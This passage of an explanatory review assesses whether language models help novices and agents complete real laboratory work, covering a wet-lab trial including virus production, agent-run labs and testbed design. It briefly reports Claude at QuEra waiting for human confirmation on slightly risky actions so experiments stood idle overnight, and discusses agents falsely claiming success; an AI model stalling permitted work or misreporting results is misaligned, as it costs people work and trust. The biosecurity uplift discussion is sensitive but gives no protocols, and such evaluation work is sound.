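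The team had expected completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the much lower rates that occurred, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many.

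Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts made before the results were known by 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. The trial rules out a rate near 27% for the group with models, because 4 of its 77 members finished, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. The forecasters may still have been right about how much models multiply a beginner's chance of finishing, since the trial does not rule out the ratio of 2.25 (27/12) that their forecasts imply.

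After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The model allows for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks, and its estimate for each task draws partly on data from the others. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so if the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

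If 20% of beginners complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with language models, with an interval from 15% to 52%. A threefold improvement is therefore unlikely. The interval includes a doubling, no effect and a moderate loss, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%.

The upper limit of 2.62 is well below the ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based tasks, partly because success rates cannot exceed 100%. In the internet group, 78% succeeded at pipetting and 55% at cell culture, so even perfect advice could have multiplied those rates by no more than 1.3 and 1.8. The harder tasks had room for a large effect, but the observed ratio was about 1.5 for virus production and slightly below 1 for cloning.

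A smaller, earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had a result more favourable to AI. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with bench experience, tried to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates do not measure what beginners could do without that help.

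### Wrong advice, poor questions, unskilled hands or too little time

The cloning task shows most clearly where the help failed, because participants first had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. They could do this at a computer, where a language model should be most useful. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

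The effect of these mistakes was larger than it first appeared. The original records counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the notebooks in 2026 and found that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Their counts for each person's last attempt account for all 77 participants with models:

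| Outcome of the cloning task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with an unsuitable method | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had chosen well and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole group, twice the actual share. This estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better at lab work.

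Better advice on cloning alone would have had a limited effect on the main outcome. Only 18% of the group with models succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone had completed the cloning task, at most 18% could have completed the core sequence, unless the time saved on cloning had helped more of them produce the virus.

The counts don't show whether the model or the user caused each wrong choice. A model can give bad advice because a beginner leaves out a detail that an expert would include. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or equipment might have helped a model identify the problem.

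Beginners also have trouble recognising a bad answer. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such answers are like the silent failures in the software tests, since nothing warns a beginner before the experiment fails.

Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that benefit does not simply rise with use. But participants who were struggling may have used the models more, which could hide a real benefit.

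More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, so manual skill was less of a barrier there than the team had expected. It probably mattered more in other tasks, such as cloning, where 17 participants with models made a workable choice and still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that during the early planning of the Los Alamos study, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech had trouble with the equipment and often told volunteers to press a red button that did not exist.

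Participants' general ability or persistence also seems to have mattered, whether or not they had access to a model. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. If success at cloning and success at virus production had then been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed the core sequence. Instead, four did in one group and five in the other, though the difference could partly be chance.

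Participants with models got further through most tasks than those without, and some might have finished in a longer trial. The design makes it impossible to tell whether participants who didn't finish lacked time or skill, because the team released the tasks on different dates and participants chose which to work on.

### Whether newer models would change the result

Written benchmarks may overstate how much practical help a model gives. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the facts needed to answer them, whereas a beginner has to decide which facts matter, ask for help and act on the answer. The trial gives this interpretation some support, because models that outscored most virologists on written questions brought beginners no detectable gain on the main outcome.

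The other reading is that the trial was too small and its models are now too old. According to METR's article, four leading models came out during the trial. Torres says that newer models seem less likely to invent DNA sequences, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found. This evidence concerns the models' advice and doesn't show how many beginners would now succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis also comes partly from SecureBio, a non-profit with a stake in the question because it developed the virology test.

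The two readings are compatible. In cloning, at least 31 participants made a wrong choice that could be tested entirely on a computer. A written benchmark with the kind of incomplete questions beginners ask might have revealed this weakness without a laboratory, but it could not have measured how well people carry out good advice.

Newer written tests use less tidy material. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Results with one-sentence hints indicated that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted, like the agents in ToolBench-X that could work around a fault once someone described it. Each agent attempted each task only once. The criteria also reflect what the laboratory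 chose, so they could penalise an equally good alternative.

No results from a comparable bench trial with 2026 models appear to be available yet, though the team behind the 2025 trial planned a follow-up for later in 2026. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters who had learned the first results gave a median prediction that 7% of the group with models would reach the main outcome in a 2026 repeat. In groups of the same size, that would be about five people, and the main comparison would be as uncertain as before. A larger trial would reduce that uncertainty, as would a main outcome that more beginners can reach.

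Trained scientists might benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and spot some of the errors. The evidence so far comes mainly from written plans. The Hindustan Times reports that PhD-level biologists using Anthropic's newer models wrote better protocols for difficult virology experiments, and did so faster, than colleagues with only the internet. Every protocol still contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. Using trained staff or a robot, as in the agent-designed experiments of the next section, can solve the problem of a beginner's lack of skill, but they still need correct instructions.

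## Laboratories in which AI agents completed the work

In five projects from 2025 and 2026, trained scientists or machines did the bench work and AI agents reached a real laboratory goal. These projects are the best evidence that agents' abilities carry over to physical experiments, although a success doesn't show that a benchmark score would have predicted it. The agents' share of the work varied a lot:

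| Project | Goal | Who did the physical work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA | Store data in DNA and read it back | Robotic arms and more than 20 types of instrument | The team, against the original data |
| GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio | More bacterial colonies from the same amount of DNA | Scientists, and a robot in one test | The two companies, with DNA sequencing |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks | Cheaper protein | Ginkgo's robots, with some final tests by hand | The two companies |
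| Google's VERID | Accurate dilutions of dye | A liquid-handling robot | Google's researchers |
| Vibe Calibration | Working settings for 112 qubits | Electronic instruments, with people reconnecting cables | The team, partly against an expert's results |

### Data written into DNA

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which several language-model agents divide up an experiment. They search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the control code and analyse the results. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version, and *Nature* published the work more than a year later, in November 2026.

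In the longest test, software encoded digital data as DNA sequences, instruments made and stored the strands, a sequencer read them, and software decoded the data. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that one message was "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change".

*AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the whole DNA storage cycle took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without error. The longest run on the colour-mixing devices at Argonne was 387 commands. If every one of the 11,382 operations had to succeed and failures were independent, a 50% chance of finishing would require 99.994% reliability per operation. The real requirement was probably much lower, because DNA storage normally relies on many copies of each strand and on codes that can rebuild missing parts, so some operations can go wrong without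 damaging the message. The news reports don't mention how many times the team ran the full cycle.

Exact recovery is still a convincing check because the correct answer is known in advance and is hard to get by luck. The same is true of another test, in which AutoDNA found a cancer mutation that a clinic had already detected. AutoDNA also matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes.

Much of this success comes from the equipment. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* describes how the engineers turned each instrument's abilities into services with a plain-language description and a common code interface. Other software checks the agents' programs, tracks the state of the instruments and schedules their use. The agents therefore work with something much like the tidy set of tools in a software benchmark. People restock the reagents and maintain the machines, so the agents don't have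 to deal with two common causes of breakdowns.

### GPT-5's suggestions in human hands

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, the task at which beginners in the novice trial did no better with models than without. Scientists at the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio did the lab work. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to a standard method of joining DNA, and the scientists tried them and counted the resulting bacterial colonies. They gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round, and tested 44 variations in all. In one separate round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the finished DNA into the bacteria. The prompts were fixed, and the scientists gave GPT-5 no guidance beyond answering clarifying questions.

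The team measured each variation once, which makes the best result look better than it is. If none of the 44 changes had any effect and each measurement had a random error of 30%, the highest of the 44 would still be expected to show an improvement of about 66%. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio therefore retested the top eight, and many of the improvements shrank. One variation from the fifth round still performed 2.6 times as well as the standard method over three repeats.

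The best change to the second step gave a 36-fold gain, and the two changes together gave a 79-fold gain, also over three repeats. Most of the combined gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria. The smaller gain came from the scientifically newer change, in which GPT-5 added two proteins that help matching ends of DNA pair up. Either protein alone gave worse results than the standard method, so the altered temperatures and timing do not by themselves explain the gain.

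The study compared GPT-5's changes only with the standard protocol. Nobody gave the same 57 experiments to a human expert or to a program that picks changes at random, so the study shows that GPT-5 had useful ideas but not that they were better than an expert's. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, OpenAI's Miles Wang calls the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

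A robot then repeated one of the early improvements. It measured a 2.13-fold gain, compared with 2.39-fold when people did the work, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies as they did. If people got 100 colonies with the standard method and 239 with the new one, the robot would have got roughly 10 and 21. It ranked the two methods correctly but performed both badly, which readers could not tell from the ratios alone.

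### Thirty thousand protein recipes

Red Queen Bio's scientists could test only 57 of GPT-5's suggestions by hand, while robots at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston could test thousands of GPT-5's designs in each round. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months, with 29,527 recipes and 480 plates. The task was to make a fluorescent protein cheaply in a solution containing the working parts of broken-up bacteria. Each plate held 78 recipes, repeated four times each, plus controls and samples of known concentration for calibration.

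The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 reported in an earlier paper from Michael Jewett's laboratory. The two recipes were not tested side by side. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Jewett calls the work "a pretty big deal".

How much of the saving belongs to GPT-5 is harder to say. The cost follows from

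cost per gram = cost per litre of solution / grams of protein per litre

which was $1,676 / 2.4 in the earlier work and about $1,283 / 3.04 in the new recipe. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier cost. Smith and colleagues' standard set-up used less of both, in the same amounts for every reaction unless they noted otherwise. By their figures, these two ingredients account for roughly four fifths of the fall in cost per litre, so most of that part of the saving seems to have come from the set-up.

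GPT-5 found recipes that made more protein with less extract. But Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and changed the DNA design after the third round. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the earlier paper. Performance jumped, but nobody can tell which change caused the improvement because they were all made at once.

The staff wrote all the robots' protocols and loaded and unloaded the materials. They also solved problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%, which GPT-5 reported in its notes. The staff adjusted the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%.

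Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates, but all the designs had already passed an automatic check. The check rejected enough designs that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed. In one of the flawed plates, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand. Every well in that plate received only two sugars, so none made protein.

In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and graded the designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, so the grades did not obviously predict the results, though Smith and colleagues did not settle whether the grades were predictive.

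Results also changed with the container. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates that the robots used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached the solution. That was the lowest plate result among the six finalists. The finalist with the highest plate result came fifth in tubes, although its plate measurements varied widely. Rankings can shift between two containers in one laboratory, so a shift between a benchmark and a laboratory would not be surprising. One recipe was also tested on twelve other proteins and made clearly visible amounts of six.

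### How controls overturned a result at Google

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduced agents that design molecules and test them with laboratory robots. VERID, the software that connects the agents to the robots, keeps a digital twin of the equipment, a running record of where everything is, how much liquid each well holds and how many pipette tips remain. Before a robot moves, VERID copies this record and runs the agent's program on the copy.

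*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) tested VERID with dyes and water. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the software rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips. When a communication failure interrupted a later run, the stored record let the work continue from that point. An agent with such a record has a better starting point than one that has lost a pipette's confirmation and doesn't know what is in the vial, but it still has only the software's account of the liquid.

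That account can be far from the truth, as another dye test showed. The agent was meant to halve the concentration at each step, but for three of the four dyes the measured concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Over ten steps, a factor of 1.45 would dilute the dye about 41 times instead of 1,024. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched side-view video of the wells and found that the pipette tips were at the bottom, where dense dye collected and the floor partly blocked the openings.

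With the tips 1.5 mm higher and a better mixing routine, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. The agent's guess was close, but a person had to find the cause. VERID's simulation could not have caught the problem in advance, because it tracks volumes but not how dye spreads through water.

Google's agents also searched for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the system at one point concluded that it had found better molecules. But controls, which are measurements in which a real effect should be absent, showed that the molecules did not truly recognise myoglobin. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

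The usual reason for such a mistake is that a molecule sticks to many things, including the test equipment. 张 doesn't describe the controls in detail, but with invented numbers and a control that leaves out the target, the results might look like this:

| Molecule | Signal with myoglobin | Signal without myoglobin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| New | 90 | 88 | 2 |

The new molecule does better in the first column but much worse in the last. Repeating the first measurement wouldn't show whether the molecule binds strongly or is just generally sticky, because either would produce a signal near 90. Worse, an agent that keeps trying to raise the number in the first column will design stickier and stickier molecules while that number improves every round.

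The agent did revise its approach after evidence against it. The A-Lab's software could not do this because it lacked a measurement that would have exposed its errors. Zhang does not say whether the agent asked for the controls or a researcher insisted on them, which affects how impressive the revision is. Zhang also does not give the number of repeats or the size of the later improvement. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

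### Calibrating a 112-qubit processor

Before a quantum processor can be used, someone has to find the right frequency and pulse strength for each of its qubits, the units that hold its data. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had an agent do this for a 112-qubit chip in Beijing. The agent produced valid results for 108 qubits in 4.7 hours. The other four had failed an earlier quality check, and the software dropped them instead of recording doubtful values.

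The agent followed a set of "skills", which are decision trees based on how experts work. Each specifies a measurement, a test for accepting the result and what to do if the test fails. For many settings, the fitted curve must have an R² above 0.9. The team built the skills in stages. First, an expert supervised every step on a single qubit. The agent then worked alone on a 16-qubit chip but called an expert when it met an unknown error, and the solution was added to the skills. By the time the agent started on the large chip, its skills already included a good deal of human troubleshooting.

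Xu and colleagues describe the 4.7-hour session as free of human intervention, though its first 1.2 hours include time for reconnecting cables by hand. Their procedure was also to revise the skills until a run on the 112-qubit chip passed without help, so that success is weaker evidence of performance on the next chip than the result of a first attempt would be.

The team estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the same job. In a direct comparison on 16 of the qubits, one expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6. The expert and the agent agreed on 14 of the 16. The team also ran the calibration three times on eight qubits, switching the system off between runs, and got nearly the same settings each time.

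The expert did better in one respect. An oscillation like the one in the diamond sensor's Ramsey measurement faded after a median of 14.4 microseconds with the expert's settings and 7.9 with the agent's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where it is least sensitive to magnetic disturbance, and the agent had stopped near that point. The shorter time doesn't indicate a fault in the chip, as Xu and colleagues say, but someone using the chip would still prefer the expert's settings. A count of calibrated qubits doesn't measure this difference.

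### Stronger models or easier settings

These agents may have succeeded because models have become good enough for laboratory work. Alternatively, much of their success may be due to the settings, which gave them a clear numerical goal, equipment built or adapted for them, and people who dealt with whatever went wrong.

Xu and colleagues' tests of different models are some of the best evidence for the first explanation. They gave four versions of their agent an unfamiliar skill for another chip. A version with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) followed it in all six sessions. Both versions with 4 billion parameters failed, and one of them repeated the procedure from its training. So good instructions aren't enough for a model that is too weak to follow them. The weaker model in the microscope experiment also made no progress after being told about the jammed motor.

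But the second 35-billion version, which differed from the successful one only in its training data, sometimes reverted to its old procedure. Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose model without this training, made 69 tool calls on the original task and did not reliably carry out the requested measurements. It ran in a different harness, which may partly explain this. Training on this particular job still seems to have mattered as much as size.

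A protein design study allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets. Claude followed a protocol written by experts, selecting the binding sites and running specialised design software. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* reports that when each model handled several targets together, 22.6% of designs from Claude Opus 4.8 bound to their targets, compared with 26.7% from an early version of the stronger model Mythos. When Mythos worked on one target per session, its share rose to 35.1%.

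Changing the model added 4 points and reorganising the work added 8. If the three campaigns were about equally large, with some 440 designs each, chance could easily produce the 4-point difference. Chance is less likely to produce the 8-point difference, but designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so both figures are less certain than the number of designs suggests.

The Ginkgo project supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 designed the recipes in every round, but the largest improvement came when the team gave it better materials, more tools and a paper to read. Agents in the other projects also depended on human contributions, the most important being the instrument interfaces in AutoDNA, the scientists' manual work at Red Queen Bio and the side-view video at Google.

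A numerical goal also made silent failures visible. Google's agent noticed the bad dilutions because it could compare the measured factor of 1.45 with the expected factor of 2. A numerical goal helps less when it measures the wrong thing, as the one in the myoglobin screen turned out to do.

The settings therefore explain more of the results than the models do, at least in these cases, but they can't explain everything. The two unaided runs on the tunnelling microscope had no numerical pass mark, and the agents still produced tips that an expert accepted. A model must also be capable enough to benefit from a helpful setting, and it isn't clear that any of the 2023 or 2024 agents in the earlier sections could have done the work described here.

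### Which successes become public

Laboratories choose what to publish, and a failed attempt rarely becomes a paper. If 20 teams each try something that has a 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Readers then see only the successes. A success rate therefore can't be calculated from five published successes, even if all five are real.

Most of the evidence also comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI tested its own model with business partners, Google tested its own software, and the academic teams tested systems they had built. AutoDNA's code and data are public, so others can at least check them for mistakes.

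Anthropic has the same conflict of interest in its protein study but handled it better than most. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. All 90 designs for the remaining target failed, which would have been hard to predict from the computer scores. The study had no comparison group of human experts with the same tools and budget, so even here we can't tell whether Claude did better than they would have.

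## What a realistic laboratory testbed would need

A testbed is a physical or simulated set-up for testing agents under controlled, repeatable conditions. Each earlier case has some of what a good testbed needs, such as planted faults on a real microscope, exact records in simulators, or saved checkpoints from a diamond-sensor project. None combines real equipment, many repeated faults and a reliable check of the outcome.

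The closest published example is QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026). QuEra's quantum computers need lasers that stay at an exact frequency. A disturbance can push a laser to a different wavelength, where it settles and appears to be working normally. An expert needs five to ten minutes to bring it back. QuEra had Claude develop a recovery program on a test rig worth about $0.7 million. The team then caused seven types of disturbance 100 times each, without telling the program which type had occurred. The program restored the laser 695 times out of 700. It reported success only when a wavelength measurement matched the target, and it never did so at a wrong wavelength.

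This is limited evidence about agents, because the 700 trials tested fixed code that Claude had written earlier, with no language model running. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of this and similar projects by the consultancy noze, Claude had developed the code against the same disturbances used in the trials and could not diagnose problems with the physical hardware. The test design is still worth copying, but with a live agent and faults it has not encountered before.

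### Measuring the instrument and planting the faults

Before testing an agent, testers should measure the instrument's repeatability, which is how much its readings vary when nothing changes. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent overlooked a fault or had no chance of seeing it. Suppose they add an offset of 1 to the instrument from the first section, whose readings have a standard deviation of 2. The average of four readings of a standard has a standard error of 1, so the offset would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 readings, it would be obvious. An agent with time for only four readings shouldn't lose marks for missing it.

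Repeatability also depends on the sample. *La Agente Óptima* used a robotic platform that measures how droplets sit on a surface. The platform's readings varied 20% to 62% less than the conventional method's, depending on the surface. Testers should therefore measure repeatability on each kind of sample the agents will handle.

They then need a schedule of faults, which they draw at random in advance and use for every agent. They should disclose some of the faults, as the Boston College team did with the jammed motor, so that they can test recovery separately from diagnosis. Some runs should have no fault, or an agent that always blamed the equipment would score well. For a pipetting robot, the schedule might include these conditions:

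| Condition | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Everything works normally | Finish the task and report no fault |
| Disclosed fault | The agent learns that one pipette delivers 20% too little | Use another pipette or correct the dose |
| Undisclosed fault with an error message | The gripper stops halfway through a transfer | Find out where the plate is before trying again |
| Undisclosed silent fault | The balance reads 2% too high | Weigh a standard and correct the readings |
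| Working parts that interact badly | Solvent evaporates from a warm vial between doses | Notice the lost weight and change the timing |
| No supportable answer | Two samples differ by less than the method can detect | Report that the data cannot separate them |

The testers should also keep some fault types secret and replace them after each round, since developers could otherwise prepare for them.

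Because a testbed has to include far more faults than a laboratory would have, its overall score can be misleading, as an example with invented success rates shows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fault | 95% | 90% |
| Runs with an announced fault | 60% | 90% |
| Runs with a silent fault | 10% | 60% |
| Average if the three are equally common | 55% | 80% |
| Average if they make up 90%, 7% and 3% of runs | 90.0% | 89.1% |

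Agent B performs much better than agent A on a testbed with equal shares, but the two perform almost equally well in a laboratory where faults are rare. Agent A is still the more dangerous choice, because silent faults spoil 2.7% of its laboratory runs, compared with 1.2% of agent B's. If the testers publish a success rate for each type of fault, a laboratory can weight those rates by how often each fault appears in its own breakdown records.

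### Tasks without an answer and checks the agent cannot influence

A realistic testbed should include some tasks that have no solution. In one experiment in *La Agente Óptima*, an agent mixed liquids to reach a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets a surface) of 65° ± 1°. It noticed and corrected a measurement failure, and brought the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing the mixture.

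In ordinary research, it is often hard to know whether an agent is right to conclude that a task can't be done. Testers can be sure if they have removed an ingredient they know the task requires. They should also include a nearly identical task that can be done, so that an agent gains nothing by always giving up.

Another control tests whether an agent uses its measurements at all. *La Agente Óptima* cites an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured outcomes. The agents did about as well as before, which suggests that they were using prior knowledge to choose candidates. Such an agent could look skilled on familiar chemistry but fail to notice that an instrument had drifted.

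A testbed needs to check the final result with an instrument and software that the agent can't control. The dispute over the A-Lab arose partly because the laboratory identified its own products. QuEra ran an independent check after Claude adjusted the laser's feedback settings. According to noze, a specialist tuned the same laser by hand without seeing Claude's settings. A separate instrument then measured the noise with each set. QuEra reports that the two sets performed equally well over most of the range. But the manual settings left a strong resonance near 220 kHz, which doesn't show on the instruments people normally watch during tuning.

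Experts should also attempt the faulty runs with the same information and time limits as the agents. They should not know about undisclosed faults in advance, unlike the operator who tried the bent tip at Boston College.

### Scoring five abilities separately

A single success rate would hide the differences between noticing a problem, diagnosing it and recovering from it. It would also hide whether the agent knows when to stop. Each ability needs its own score, and most need a second figure to stop agents from earning marks with a fixed habit:

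| Ability | Main score | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of undisclosed faults that the agent reports | False alarms in runs without a fault |
| Diagnosing | Share of undisclosed faults for which it names the right cause | Share that an expert could diagnose from the same readings |
| Recovering | Share of faulty runs that reach the right result | Samples and time used |
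| Abstaining | Share of impossible tasks on which it gives no answer | Share of possible tasks on which it gives no answer |
| Asking for help | Share of faults beyond its control for which it calls a person | Unnecessary calls |

A trial at the biotechnology company Genentech shows how the scores can differ. Claude was running a test that measures the amount of protein in a sample when the protein solution foamed. Anthropic reports that researchers had to explain to Claude that the resulting errors were physical failures, not software bugs. Claude had noticed the errors but misdiagnosed them. According to noze, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. After the researchers explained the cause, it used a clean well and mixed less. It would have scored well on noticing the errors, badly on diagnosing them, and well on recovery only after it was told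 the cause.

A testbed would also need to count unnecessary calls for help, because they can delay experiments. noze reports that during QuEra's project, Claude often waited for a person to confirm actions it considered slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. Another laboratory might decide differently, but it would need the count to do so.

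The testers should also count false claims of success separately from admitted failures. In their survey of soft-matter laboratories, Chen and colleagues propose further measures, including cost, robustness to drift and the number of broken constraints.

### Four levels of testing

No single kind of test can provide all this at a reasonable price. A practical programme would use four levels, with most of the runs at the cheaper ones:

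| Level | Main cost | What it measures well | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Model fees and the original experiment | Thousands of judgements about real readings | The effects of the agent's own actions |
| Simulation | Building the simulator | Whole runs with an exact record of the true state | Anything the developers left out |
| Real instruments with planted faults | Equipment, samples, repairs and staff | Responses to known faults in real conditions | Faults that nobody thought of or could safely plant |
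| Ordinary laboratory use | Samples and time lost when the agent fails | How often faults occur and what they cost | Faults that nobody notices, and very rare ones |

The results at each level should predict those at the next. To check this, testers would give the same agents matching tasks at both levels and write down the expected success rate for each type of fault before running the tasks at the second level. If agents recovered from 90% of partial liquid transfers in a simulator but only 60% at the bench, the testers would look for what the simulator lacks, add it and predict again. The new prediction has to cover different faults or another instrument, because a simulator adjusted to fit one set of results will match that set.

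Testing whether results at one level predict the ranking at the other requires several agents. Three agents would rank in the same order at both levels by chance one time in six, and five would do so one time in 120.

QuEra has some data from both of the upper levels. Its test rig was in a working laboratory, where the laser jumped to another wavelength on its own 43 times over several weeks. QuEra says the program recovered it every time. That agrees with the 99.3% success rate on planted faults, but 43 successes are also compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. These recoveries can't be used to check the results for other planted faults, such as a blocked beam.

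### Why loading instructions is not the same as running them

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, illustrates the gap between a valid plan and a successful experiment. It turns a plain-language request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2025). Language models plan the steps, calculate the amounts and check the plan for mistakes. Ordinary code then converts the plan into the robot's file format.

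The team compared the plans with expert-written ones for five experiments. The easiest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest was a series of timed reactions that required moving vials between plates. The version with the most accurate amounts was typically off by about 3% of the range from the smallest to the largest amount.

The journal version, *AutoLabs*, adds three checks of the files themselves:

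| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot's software loads the file | Always for experiments 1 to 4, with occasional problems for experiment 5 |
| The robot's software runs the file while the arms stay still | Successful for all five |
| The robot carries out the experiment | Successful for experiments 1 and 2 |

The team reports no physical runs of the other three experiments, which may have failed or never been tried. AutoLabs passed all five experiments in the dry run, but there is no evidence that it passed all five in physical runs.

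The first two checks confirm that the robot can follow the instructions, but not that the instructions are right. When an expert worked with AutoLabs on the final plans, the expert overlooked missing stirring commands in experiment 3, and caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates in experiment 4. Both plans loaded successfully, and both experiments passed the dry run. A plan that leaves a sample unstirred is still valid, so it loads, and the dry run can't reveal the poor mixing because the robot's arms don't move and no sample is present.

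Wrong amounts can pass in the same way. In experiment 2, the weaker models treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as if it were the pure chemical. One 500-microlitre sample should contain 0.4% ethylene carbonate, or 2 microlitres, which requires 200 microlitres of the 1% solution. A plan with this mistake would add only 2 microlitres of the solution. The robot would carry out the plan without reporting an error, and the sample would contain a hundredth of the intended amount.

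Even when a physical run is completed, its result has to be measured. The account of the two runs gives no concentrations for the finished samples. This matters especially for experiment 1, because people use calibration samples to correct other instruments, so an error in the samples would affect every later measurement on those instruments.

### Why some failures appear only in whole runs

Testing each part separately cannot reveal an emergent failure, because each part works as specified. For example, noze explains that foam bubbles at Genentech changed the volume the pipette drew up, interfered with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distorted the final optical reading. Testing the pipette with water would not have revealed these problems.

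The software for the droplet platform in *La Agente Óptima* sends requests and results through shared channels without identifying numbers. If two experiments ran at once, each could receive the other's measurement, and both values would look normal. The team therefore runs one experiment at a time and checks that each result comes back with the right recipe.

Testing combinations of devices helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten devices form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Some failures also take time to develop. Solvent evaporation may not matter in a ten-minute test but may ruin a ten-hour experiment. At least some test runs must therefore last as long as the real experiment and use the same kind of sample, with nobody resetting the equipment between steps.

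### How many runs are enough

Whole runs are slow, which limits what they can prove about rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n it is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

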